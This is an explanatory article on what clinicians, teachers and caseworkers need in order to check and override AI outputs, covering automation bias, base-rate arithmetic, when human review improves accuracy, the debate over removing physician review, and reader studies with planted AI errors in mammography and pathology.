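# What clinicians, teachers and caseworkers need in order to check and override AI outputs

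## What checking an AI output requires

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an automated system produces, judges it, and can step in before it takes effect. Hospitals, schools and welfare agencies rely on it heavily. Their software marks suspicious scans, proposes grades and scores families for risk, and the argument that these uses are safe rests largely on a professional checking the output and being able to overrule it. The European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems for the same reason. Whether oversight works depends on what that professional knows and is free to do, often within a few minutes.

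A radiologist on a night shift opens a head scan that software has moved to the top of the list and marked as a possible bleed. A teacher finds a grade of 58 already filled in beside a pupil's essay, with a button to confirm it. A caseworker takes a call about a family and sees a risk score of 8 out of 10 before deciding whether to send someone to the home. Each is a reviewer, meaning the professional who sees the AI output and makes or signs the decision. The patient, the pupil and the family are the persons affected, and they rarely see the screen.

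For the check to work, five requirements have to hold:

1. The reviewer and the person affected know that AI is involved.
2. The reviewer knows what the output means.
3. The reviewer knows where the system fails.
4. The reviewer can override the output, that is, depart from it.
5. The person affected can contest the decision, that is, challenge it formally.

### The requirements in practice

The teacher might take the 58 for a colleague's first mark, and the family may not know that a score exists, in which case they won't ask anyone to check it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people are not always aware that they are subject to automated decisions.

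People can also see an output without understanding what it means. A risk score of 8 out of 10 might mean an 80% chance of harm, or it might mean that the family ranks above 80% of other families, in which case the chance of harm could still be two or three per cent. Courts in the Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its results, and some followed them uncritically.

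Knowing which bleeds the software tends to miss helps a radiologist more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies and found that commercial tools caught about 95% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only about 84% of subdural bleeds, which collect between the brain and its outer covering. A radiologist who knows this can look more carefully around the edges of the brain when the software has flagged nothing. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends exercises built on a system's known failures, along with confidence scores and plain-language summaries of the reasons for an output.

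Staff often have the authority to override an AI output but can't use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers were allowed to change the category. But they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls choices that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options". Remedies on the EDPS checklist include a cap on each reviewer's workload, a job description that explicitly mentions overriding, and the right to halt the whole system without reprisal.

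To override an AI output, a reviewer must also be able to form an independent opinion. Reviewers could lose this ability after working with automated help, a problem known as deskilling. Under the checklist, organisations should test reviewers from time to time without the system.

Even a capable reviewer will miss things, and the person affected often has facts that neither the reviewer nor the software has. For example, a pupil may know that the essay answered last year's question, or a family may know that the record belongs to a cousin. To use such facts, the people affected need someone with the power to change the result and an explanation full enough to let them understand and challenge the decision. The EDPS says organisations must provide that explanation.

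Sterz and colleagues reach a similar list by asking what a reviewer needs to avert a risk. The reviewer must have an action available that would avert it (causal power), know of both the risk and the action (epistemic access), be able to decide on the action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). The first three requirements above cover epistemic access, and override covers causal power. Self-control depends largely on time and attention. Information alone doesn't supply fitting intentions. The EDPS describes a European Commission experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, in which participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

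Checking an AI output requires more than AI literacy, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as the ability to use AI tools effectively and to good purpose. People take their literacy with them when they change jobs, but they also need readiness, which is having the knowledge, information, time and authority to judge an output and act on that judgement. Readiness depends on the post and the particular system as much as on the person. A caseworker who understands machine learning well is not ready if she has four minutes per call and a manager who counts overrides against her, while a radiologist who could not explain a neural network may be ready if he knows what his tool misses. Literacy also does not guarantee good judgement of individual outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites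 a trial in which erroneous model advice misled even physicians with AI-literacy training.

### Reliance and its errors

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person observably does with a system's advice. Researchers used to ask people how much they trusted a system, but a caseworker may distrust a score and still follow it because the office expects it.

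Overreliance means accepting an output the reviewer should have rejected, as when the teacher confirms the 58 although the software misread a good essay. Underreliance means rejecting an output the reviewer should have accepted, as when the caseworker dismisses a correct high score because the last three were false alarms. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. A teacher who confirms nine correct grades and changes a tenth that is wrong has relied on the software appropriately.

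Whether a reviewer relies on a system appropriately has to be judged case by case. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100 and a reviewer accepts every output. The reviewer will be right 95% of the time but will catch none of the five errors. Researchers can easily measure how often reviewers agree with the system, but agreement rates can't distinguish this reviewer from a careful one. A study also has to record whether each output was correct. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used novices, so these studies provide little evidence about experienced professionals.

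Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output and discount evidence against it. It is one of several causes of overreliance. A reviewer with no time to read an essay, for example, will confirm a wrong grade even without this bias. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the software marked one, although the bright spot is a harmless calcification. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist fails to report a small bleed on an unmarked scan. Omission errors are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look.

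### Where the idea came from

The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s. The industry had handed more and more of flying to computers to reduce human error, and psychologists wanted to know what new errors the computers introduced. Lisanne Bainbridge had already raised the underlying worry in 1983. In a passage the EDPS quotes, she noted the irony of installing automatic control because it outperforms the operator and then asking the operator to check that it is working.

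Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center ran a series of experiments on the problem. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes one with 80 students at a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters planted errors in the aid's output to see whether the students would catch them. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

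Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they knew the gauges contradicting them were right. They still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how common and how harmful the errors it causes are, compared with those it prevents.

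The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it doesn't explain their errors. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken responsibility off their hands made more errors of both kinds, though this is a correlation among 39 people. A second experiment by Skitka found that crews of two students made no fewer errors than students working alone. This is a reason to expect less from the common remedy of adding another reviewer. However, the co-pilots had to do multiplication problems at the same time, and the EDPS checklist recommends that a second person work independently of the first on high-stakes decisions.

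The undergraduates' joystick tasks were very different from work in a radiology department, but the same tendency has appeared with newer systems. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The teacher's screen also makes correction take more effort, since confirming a grade takes one click and changing it may take a written justification.

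### Reading a flag

Interpreting an output takes some arithmetic, and the arithmetic is unintuitive. A clinic might use a test that flags 90% of people who have a disease (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (90% specificity). If 1% of the clinic's patients have the disease, a flagged patient has about an 8% chance of having it.

Counting people makes it easy to see why. Of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and the test flags nine of them. The other 990 do not have it, and the test wrongly flags a tenth of those, which is 99. That makes 108 flags, nine of them right, or 8.3%. In general, with the share of people who have the disease written as prevalence,

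share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

which here is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099). The healthy outnumber the sick by 99 to one, so a modest error rate among the healthy swamps the correct flags. With the same test, the answer changes greatly as the disease becomes more common:

| People with the disease, per 1,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
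|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |

The flag in the first row is still useful. It raises the chance of disease from 1% to 8%, and only one of the 892 people without a flag is ill. That is a good reason to look closer, but not to start treatment. A reviewer who believes every such flag will usually be wrong, and one who has learned to ignore them will miss the nine flagged people who are ill.

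Doctors have long found this difficult. David Eddy gave American physicians a similar problem about mammograms, where the right answer is just under 8%, and about 95 in 100 got it wrong, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) describes giving 160 gynaecologists a version where the right answer is about 9%; 60% of them answered 80 to 90%. After one session in which he taught them to count people, as above, instead of combining percentages, 87% could work out the answer. This is among the more encouraging results on what reviewers can learn, but the doctors were tested straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show what they remembered a year later.

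### Why accuracy figures may not transfer

The table includes one reason why a figure from one hospital may mislead another. The share of flags that are right depends on how common the condition is. Alhasan and colleagues put the sensitivity of commercial bleed detectors at 89.9% and their specificity at 95.1%. Those rates imply that about half the flags are right in an emergency department where 5% of head scans show a bleed, and about 82% in a specialist unit where 20% do. A radiologist who moves from the unit to the emergency department should therefore trust the flags much less, even though the software's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. The same applies in schools. If a drop-out warning has 90% sensitivity and specificity, 69% of its alerts are right where 20% of pupils leave early, but only 16% are right where 2% do.

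A tool's sensitivity and specificity can differ from one site to another. Hospitals have different scanners, laboratory tests, record systems and referral patterns, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, treats the resulting loss of performance as expected. An essay scorer adjusted to one school's assignments could lose accuracy for similar reasons in a school that sets different questions or has many pupils writing in a second language.

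The size of the loss is uncertain because few developers have measured it. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, screened 318 records and found six eligible studies that tested a system both where it was developed and elsewhere. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. (AUC is the chance that a system ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A small fall in AUC can hide a larger problem for reviewers, because AUC averages over every possible threshold for raising a flag and a reviewer works with only one. One neck-fracture detector kept its sensitivity (85%, then 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients. If 5% of patients had a fracture, false alarms would rise from 57 to 285 per 1,000 patients, and the share of flags that were correct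 would drop from 43% to 13%. That study was small and its selection of patients left it open to bias, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Larger failures do occur, and Sánchez cites a sepsis model, already in use, that had an AUC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it.

A reviewer therefore needs local figures. A hospital can get some of these by counting how many of the software's flags were right, provided it checks them against later scans or outcomes and does not treat the radiologist's agreement as proof. This count leaves out missed cases. To find those, someone has to review a sample of the scans the software left unmarked. The EDPS checklist recommends this kind of audit, with samples that include both negative and positive results.

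## When a human check improves on the machine alone

A hospital that knows how often its software is right can ask whether its radiologists make the final answers better or worse. A reviewer who can correct a wrong output can also replace a right one with a wrong one, so the value of a check depends on how often each happens.

### The arithmetic of a check

Let *a* be the probability that the AI's output is right. Let *r* be the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils by overriding them. A final decision is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left the output alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. Adding the two gives

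joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

With no reviewer, accuracy is simply *a*. The check therefore beats the AI alone only if

(1 − *a*)*r* > *as*, which is the same as *r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose software grades 1,000 essays and gets 900 right. A teacher reviews them all, corrects 40% of the wrong grades and spoils 5% of the right ones. She fixes 40 grades and spoils 45, which leaves 895 right, so the school would have done slightly better to send the grades out without review. If she still fixes 40 but spoils only 2% of the right grades, she spoils 18 and finishes with 922 right.

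The condition gets harder to meet as the AI gets better, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right outputs to spoil:

| AI accuracy | *r*/*s* must exceed | A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors must spoil fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% of right outputs |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.04% |

The teacher who slightly lowered accuracy when the software was right 90% of the time would help in a school where it was right only 80% of the time, raising accuracy to 84%. For a given machine accuracy, whether a check helps depends only on the ratio of *r*, the share of errors she corrects, to *s*, the share of right grades she spoils. General scepticism can't make a harmful check useful because it raises both rates together. If a warning makes the teacher twice as likely to override any grade, right or wrong, she corrects 80% of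 the errors and spoils 10% of the right grades, and accuracy at the first school falls to 89%. To improve on the software there, she has to get better at telling wrong grades from right ones.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of this condition. They add a second one, because a team can beat the AI and still do worse than the human would have done unaided. A team that beats both has what researchers call synergy, or complementarity. They also give counts from seven studies in which clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The values of *r* and *s* follow from those counts:

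| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | AI errors corrected (*r*) | Right outputs spoiled (*s*) | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 66% | 20% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 29% | 17% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 86% | 11% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 83% | 73% | 49% | 16% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, bowel inflammation | 81% | 78% | 39% | 10% | 80% |
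| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 63% | 10% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 42% | 5% | 80% |

The clinicians did better with AI than without it in all seven studies, but they outperformed the AI working alone in only three. In those three, they were already more accurate than the AI without its help, though only by a point on the spinal X-rays.

Correcting a large share of the AI's errors (a high *r*) was not enough to improve on the AI alone. The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two thirds of its errors, a far larger share than the endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions did, but they also rejected a fifth of its right answers. They corrected 203 wrong readings and rejected 249 right ones, a net loss of 46. The endoscopists had a net gain of 775, with 1,199 corrected and 424 wrongly rejected.

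Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee study doesn't fit that description well, since the radiologists intervened often. They struggled because the AI was already 80% accurate, so they could make few bad overrides without doing worse than the AI alone. Seven studies are too few for a firm conclusion, especially as five used a simulated AI and the X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. Clinicians who have already committed to a diagnosis may also defend it more stubbornly than reviewers who see the AI's answer first.

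### Costs, blind spots and changing trust

The formula counts every error equally, but a missed bleed can kill someone, while a false alarm may lead to an extra scan. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done twice the harm of each one she introduces, then 40 corrections outweigh 45 new errors, and the check is worth having despite the lower accuracy. Conversely, a caseworker who corrects minor overestimates of risk but occasionally overrides a correct warning of an emergency could raise accuracy and still leave children worse off. Reviewing also takes time that the professional could spend on something else.

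*r* also can't be worked out from the reviewer's overall accuracy, because it depends on how she does on the cases the AI gets wrong, and these may be hard for everyone. In the ECG study, the clinicians' own first diagnosis was right on 71% of the tracings that the AI read correctly and 33% of those it misread. When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, there is little to reveal it. Across the four studies in which the team did worse than the AI, clinician and AI both started out wrong on 1,082 readings, and the clinicians then reached the right answer on nine of them.

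People and AI sometimes fail on different cases. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, on written cases, combining human and AI diagnoses improved accuracy because the two made systematically different errors. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who has different information or thinks differently. A caseworker who has visited the home can catch errors that a colleague reading the same database as the AI can't.

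Finally, *r* and *s* change with experience. A reviewer who has seen 200 good outputs in a row may stop looking closely, which lowers both. After one embarrassing failure she may start overriding freely, and both rise. So figures from the first month of a pilot may not hold in the second year.

### Why reviewers correct so few errors

People are bad at the monitoring job that worried Bainbridge. Their attention fades when they watch for something that rarely happens, and a good AI system rarely makes errors. If software misreads one scan in 50, a radiologist may finish a shift without seeing an error. Bainbridge also warned that people lose skills they stop using.

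In the 1990s the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called overreliance on automation misuse and underreliance disuse. Misuse lowers *r*, and disuse raises *s*. The two researchers explained both by how people weigh trust in the machine, confidence in themselves, workload and risk, with frequent false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Research on AI has kept much of this account. Raees and Papangelis trace overreliance to complacency and a belief that the system is superior, and underreliance to people's faith in their own ability or an assumption that the advice is inferior. Disuse was common in the knee study, where radiologists who had been wrong when the AI was right kept their own answer 84% of the time.

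John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that trust in a system should match its reliability, a match they called calibration. Trust should also vary as the system's reliability changes from one situation to another. A radiologist who knows only her bleed detector's average sensitivity will trust it too much on the bleeds it detects less well, such as subdural bleeds. Campagner and colleagues add that reviewers must be able to judge themselves. A reviewer who is no more confident when she is right than when she is wrong has no good basis for deciding when to override the system.

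A low *r* can be a sensible response to the time verification takes, and not only the failure of attention or judgement these accounts describe. If a teacher needs ten minutes to read an essay properly and the software's grades are 95% right, she reads for 200 minutes on average to find each wrong grade, even if she never misses one. At 99%, she reads for nearly 17 hours. A teacher with 120 essays to return by Friday will skim, and more accurate software gives her more reason to. Some outputs take less time to verify than others. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but has to read the whole scan to confirm that an unmarked one is clear.

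The remedy depends on which account is right. Training might improve badly matched trust, but it won't give the teacher more hours.

### What the pooled studies found

The newest and largest pooling of experiments is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched the literature, selected the studies and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without it. But only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

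Their earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. Across 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average but fell 0.23 short of the better performer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments the combination beat the better performer by 0.46 where the human was stronger than the AI, but trailed it by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. We would expect this from the formula, because people who are better at a task tend to have a higher *r* and a lower *s*, and a weaker AI is easier to improve on.

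The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. They are less useful for predicting what will happen in a particular clinic, because results varied enormously between experiments and the tasks ranged from making decisions to creative work. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. The benchmark is demanding, because it uses whichever of the person or the machine turned out to be better, and an organisation choosing between them often doesn't know that beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. This was an exploratory comparison between studies, so something else about those experiments may explain it.

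In 2025 Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports from the same analysis that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

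*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most measured short-term task performance and few measured patient outcomes.

### The argument for removing the reviewer

If people help a weak AI and hinder a strong one, then improving the AI should eventually make the human check harmful. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, made this case in August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, rests on four steps:

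1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skills.
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together.
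4. Keeping doctors in the loop to correct the AI is therefore likely to make care worse.

The evidence that AI outperforms doctors is strong on written cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several of the studies. In one, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. Some comparisons put doctors at a disadvantage. Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, beat doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. There are fewer results from real care. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) includes a study of 76 real emergency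 cases in which OpenAI's o1 gave an exact or near-exact diagnosis 67% of the time and doctors did so 55% of the time.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the results probably understate what AI can do now. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the essay makes an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

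The claim that adding a doctor worsens the results of a superior AI depends largely on the 2024 meta-analysis, the 52-study review and a few direct comparisons. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports scores from three trials for doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone. In the best-known trial, on diagnostic reasoning, doctors alone scored 74%, doctors with AI 76%, and AI alone 92%. The corresponding scores were 44%, 52% and 59% on difficult published cases, and 36%, 43% and 44% on decisions about treatment and management. Involving a doctor therefore lowered the AI's score by 16 points in the diagnostic trial but by less than one point, before rounding, in the management trial. The doctors in the diagnostic trial had a chatbot to consult as they worked; they were not asked to approve or override a finished answer.

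*Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* (Lam et al., 2025) reports that physicians' input improved the diagnoses of generative AI models on complex cases.

Emanuel and his co-authors offer two reasons why doctors would do harm. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which raises *s* in the formula. It appears in about 75% of studies and is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, which lowers *r*. In an interview, *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel argued that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who overrule it are more likely to add an error than to remove one. Of 10,000 such outputs, ten are wrong, so a doctor who caught all ten would still do net harm by spoiling 11 of the other 9,990.

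### The American Medical Association's reply

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, rejects the conclusion. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that many of the studies cited in the essay were simulations and that some didn't support its thesis. Whyte also pointed to research from February 2026 in which most patients could not communicate effectively with language models, and so didn't benefit from the information the models could provide. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the prediction was about the next four years.

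In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte also denied that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, an objection that would stand even if AI won every comparison. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework released in the same week as the essay, makes doctors responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting decisions to a patient's goals, and accountable for the result. These are good reasons for a patient to want a doctor, but they don't show that a doctor who second-guesses each diagnosis will make the diagnoses more accurate, and the framework offers no evidence of this. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, expects AI to master even making sense of a messy case, but thinks Emanuel and colleagues undervalue what doctors do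 besides diagnosing and choosing treatments.

Both sides have interests at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic built around AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The AMA represents doctors, whose work is in question.

Sumant Ranji, another physician, objects that better performance on a task may not produce better health. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which AI support improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it doesn't show how AI alone would have performed. But it gives a reason to doubt that a lead of 10 or 20 points on written cases will carry over to patients.

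The essay's conclusion is also weaker than its arithmetic suggests, because nobody has to review every output. Imagine 10,000 cases, of which 9,500 are routine and 500 are unusual. The AI is right on 99% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones, for a total of 9,705. A doctor who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right outputs would lower that total to about 9,338 by reviewing every case, but raise it to 9,770 by reviewing only the unusual ones. The AMA's framework allows for this, since it asks doctors to help define "where human oversight remains essential". But someone has to know beforehand which cases are unusual, and the software may not identify them.

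## Radiologists and pathologists shown wrong AI readings

In routine work, nobody knows which AI outputs are wrong, so nobody can count how many of the errors reviewers catch. In reader experiments, researchers can count them because they use scans or tissue slides whose correct reading they already know from a biopsy, years of follow-up or an expert panel. They show these to specialists alongside an AI reading that is sometimes wrong. Some researchers write the AI readings themselves and plant the errors, while others run a real system and include cases it got wrong. In the better designs, the same specialists also read the same cases without AI, weeks apart so that they have time to forget them, and researchers compare the two readings to see which mistakes the AI caused.

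### Planted errors

The usual benchmark is an experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings. The category helps determine what happens to the patient next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

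| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall, if 70% of suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Dratsch and colleagues did not report the last column, which applies the joint-accuracy formula to their percentages, with the suggestions right in 28 of 40 cases. For the inexperienced group that is 0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8%, or about 62%. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced group improved on the suggestions, and only by one percentage point. If those radiologists kept correcting wrong suggestions and misreading cases the AI got right at the same rates, they would do worse than the suggestions once these were right more than 72% of the time.

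The very experienced group averaged 15.2 years in the job, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that the group contained only five people, so their 45.5% is a rough figure. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

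The study also had no readings without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors the wrong suggestions caused. A radiologist who chose the wrong category after a wrong suggestion may have followed it, or may have found the mammogram hard and made the same mistake independently. The fall from about 80% to 20% is probably too steep for difficulty alone to explain.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists looked at the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked without AI in the first session. In the others, they saw AI results that the researchers had made up, which marked four cancers as normal and eight healthy chests as abnormal. Without AI, the radiologists failed to follow up the four cancers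 2.7% of the time. With it, this rose to between 20.7% and 33%, depending on how the researchers presented the results. Unnecessary follow-up of the eight healthy chests rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86%.

This is much firmer evidence that wrong outputs lead radiologists away from right answers, though it comes from few people. One of the six radiologists saw through the cover story, so only five read the four cancers, giving 20 readings per session. Bernstein and colleagues also found that radiologists went along with false alarms slightly more often when told that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86% against 80.5%). The researchers suspect that radiologists feel legally safer agreeing with a recorded AI result, in which case part of what looks like misplaced trust is self-protection.

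### Cancers the software left unmarked

Omission errors are harder to study with invented outputs, because a convincing system has to mark some things and leave others unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial product's real mistakes. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in Britain, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with AI six weeks later. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. On the 14 cancers in the set that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

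Bernstein and colleagues describe an older experiment that found a similar gap with earlier detection software. On mammograms where the software had missed the cancer, readers working without it identified 46% of cases correctly, while a separate group using it identified 21%.

The gaze data help explain how such errors arise. A radiologist can miss a tumour by never looking at it or by looking at it and judging it harmless, and the written report is the same in both cases. Taib and colleagues found that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot), 0.44 per second against 0.47 without AI. They concluded that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). This would make omission errors especially hard to correct by asking people to be more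 critical of AI, because a reader who has not searched properly has no opinion of her own to compare with the software's.

However, the change in gaze was tiny. A mammogram with no marks took a median of 25 seconds to read, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, so the difference comes to less than one fixation per mammogram. This alone seems unlikely to have caused a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it, but an average over the whole image can't show how many did.

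The set also contained 14 normal mammograms on which the software had marked something suspicious. Surprisingly, the readers did better on these with AI, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie shows one such mammogram, on which six of the ten readers marked a false positive without AI and only two did with it, although the software displayed three marks. The marks had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, so the low scores may have reassured readers.

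The order of the rounds could also explain the results, because everyone read without AI first. If readers simply became less inclined to call women back in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as Taib and colleagues found. Having half the readers start with AI would have helped to test this.

Correct AI marks can help direct radiologists' attention to lesions. In a Dutch study described in RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately and spent longer looking at the regions that contained lesions. Taib and colleagues, however, saw no change in fixations when the marks were correct. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study of chest X-rays, suggests that radiologists' responses to AI marks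 also vary with the type of imaging.

### Errors under the microscope

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, gave eight French pathologists 115 tissue slides from the larynx and nearby throat to diagnose with and without a real AI system. The slides ranged from healthy tissue through low-grade and high-grade dysplasia (precancerous changes) to invasive carcinoma. Missing a carcinoma is the most dangerous mistake because it delays treatment.

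With AI, the pathologists missed 35 of 312 carcinoma readings. In 19 of these the AI was also wrong, and in five of the 19 the same pathologist had found the carcinoma without AI. A recently certified pathologist and a community pathologist who did not specialise in this area made the worst of these errors, accepting AI readings of low-grade dysplasia or healthy tissue. Two head-and-neck specialists also missed carcinomas but called them high-grade dysplasia, a less harmful mistake. The screen had labelled every wrong AI reading as low-confidence. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that young pathologists are the most vulnerable to overreliance. They may be right, but the evidence is a handful of readings from four people, and lack of specialist knowledge could matter as much as age.

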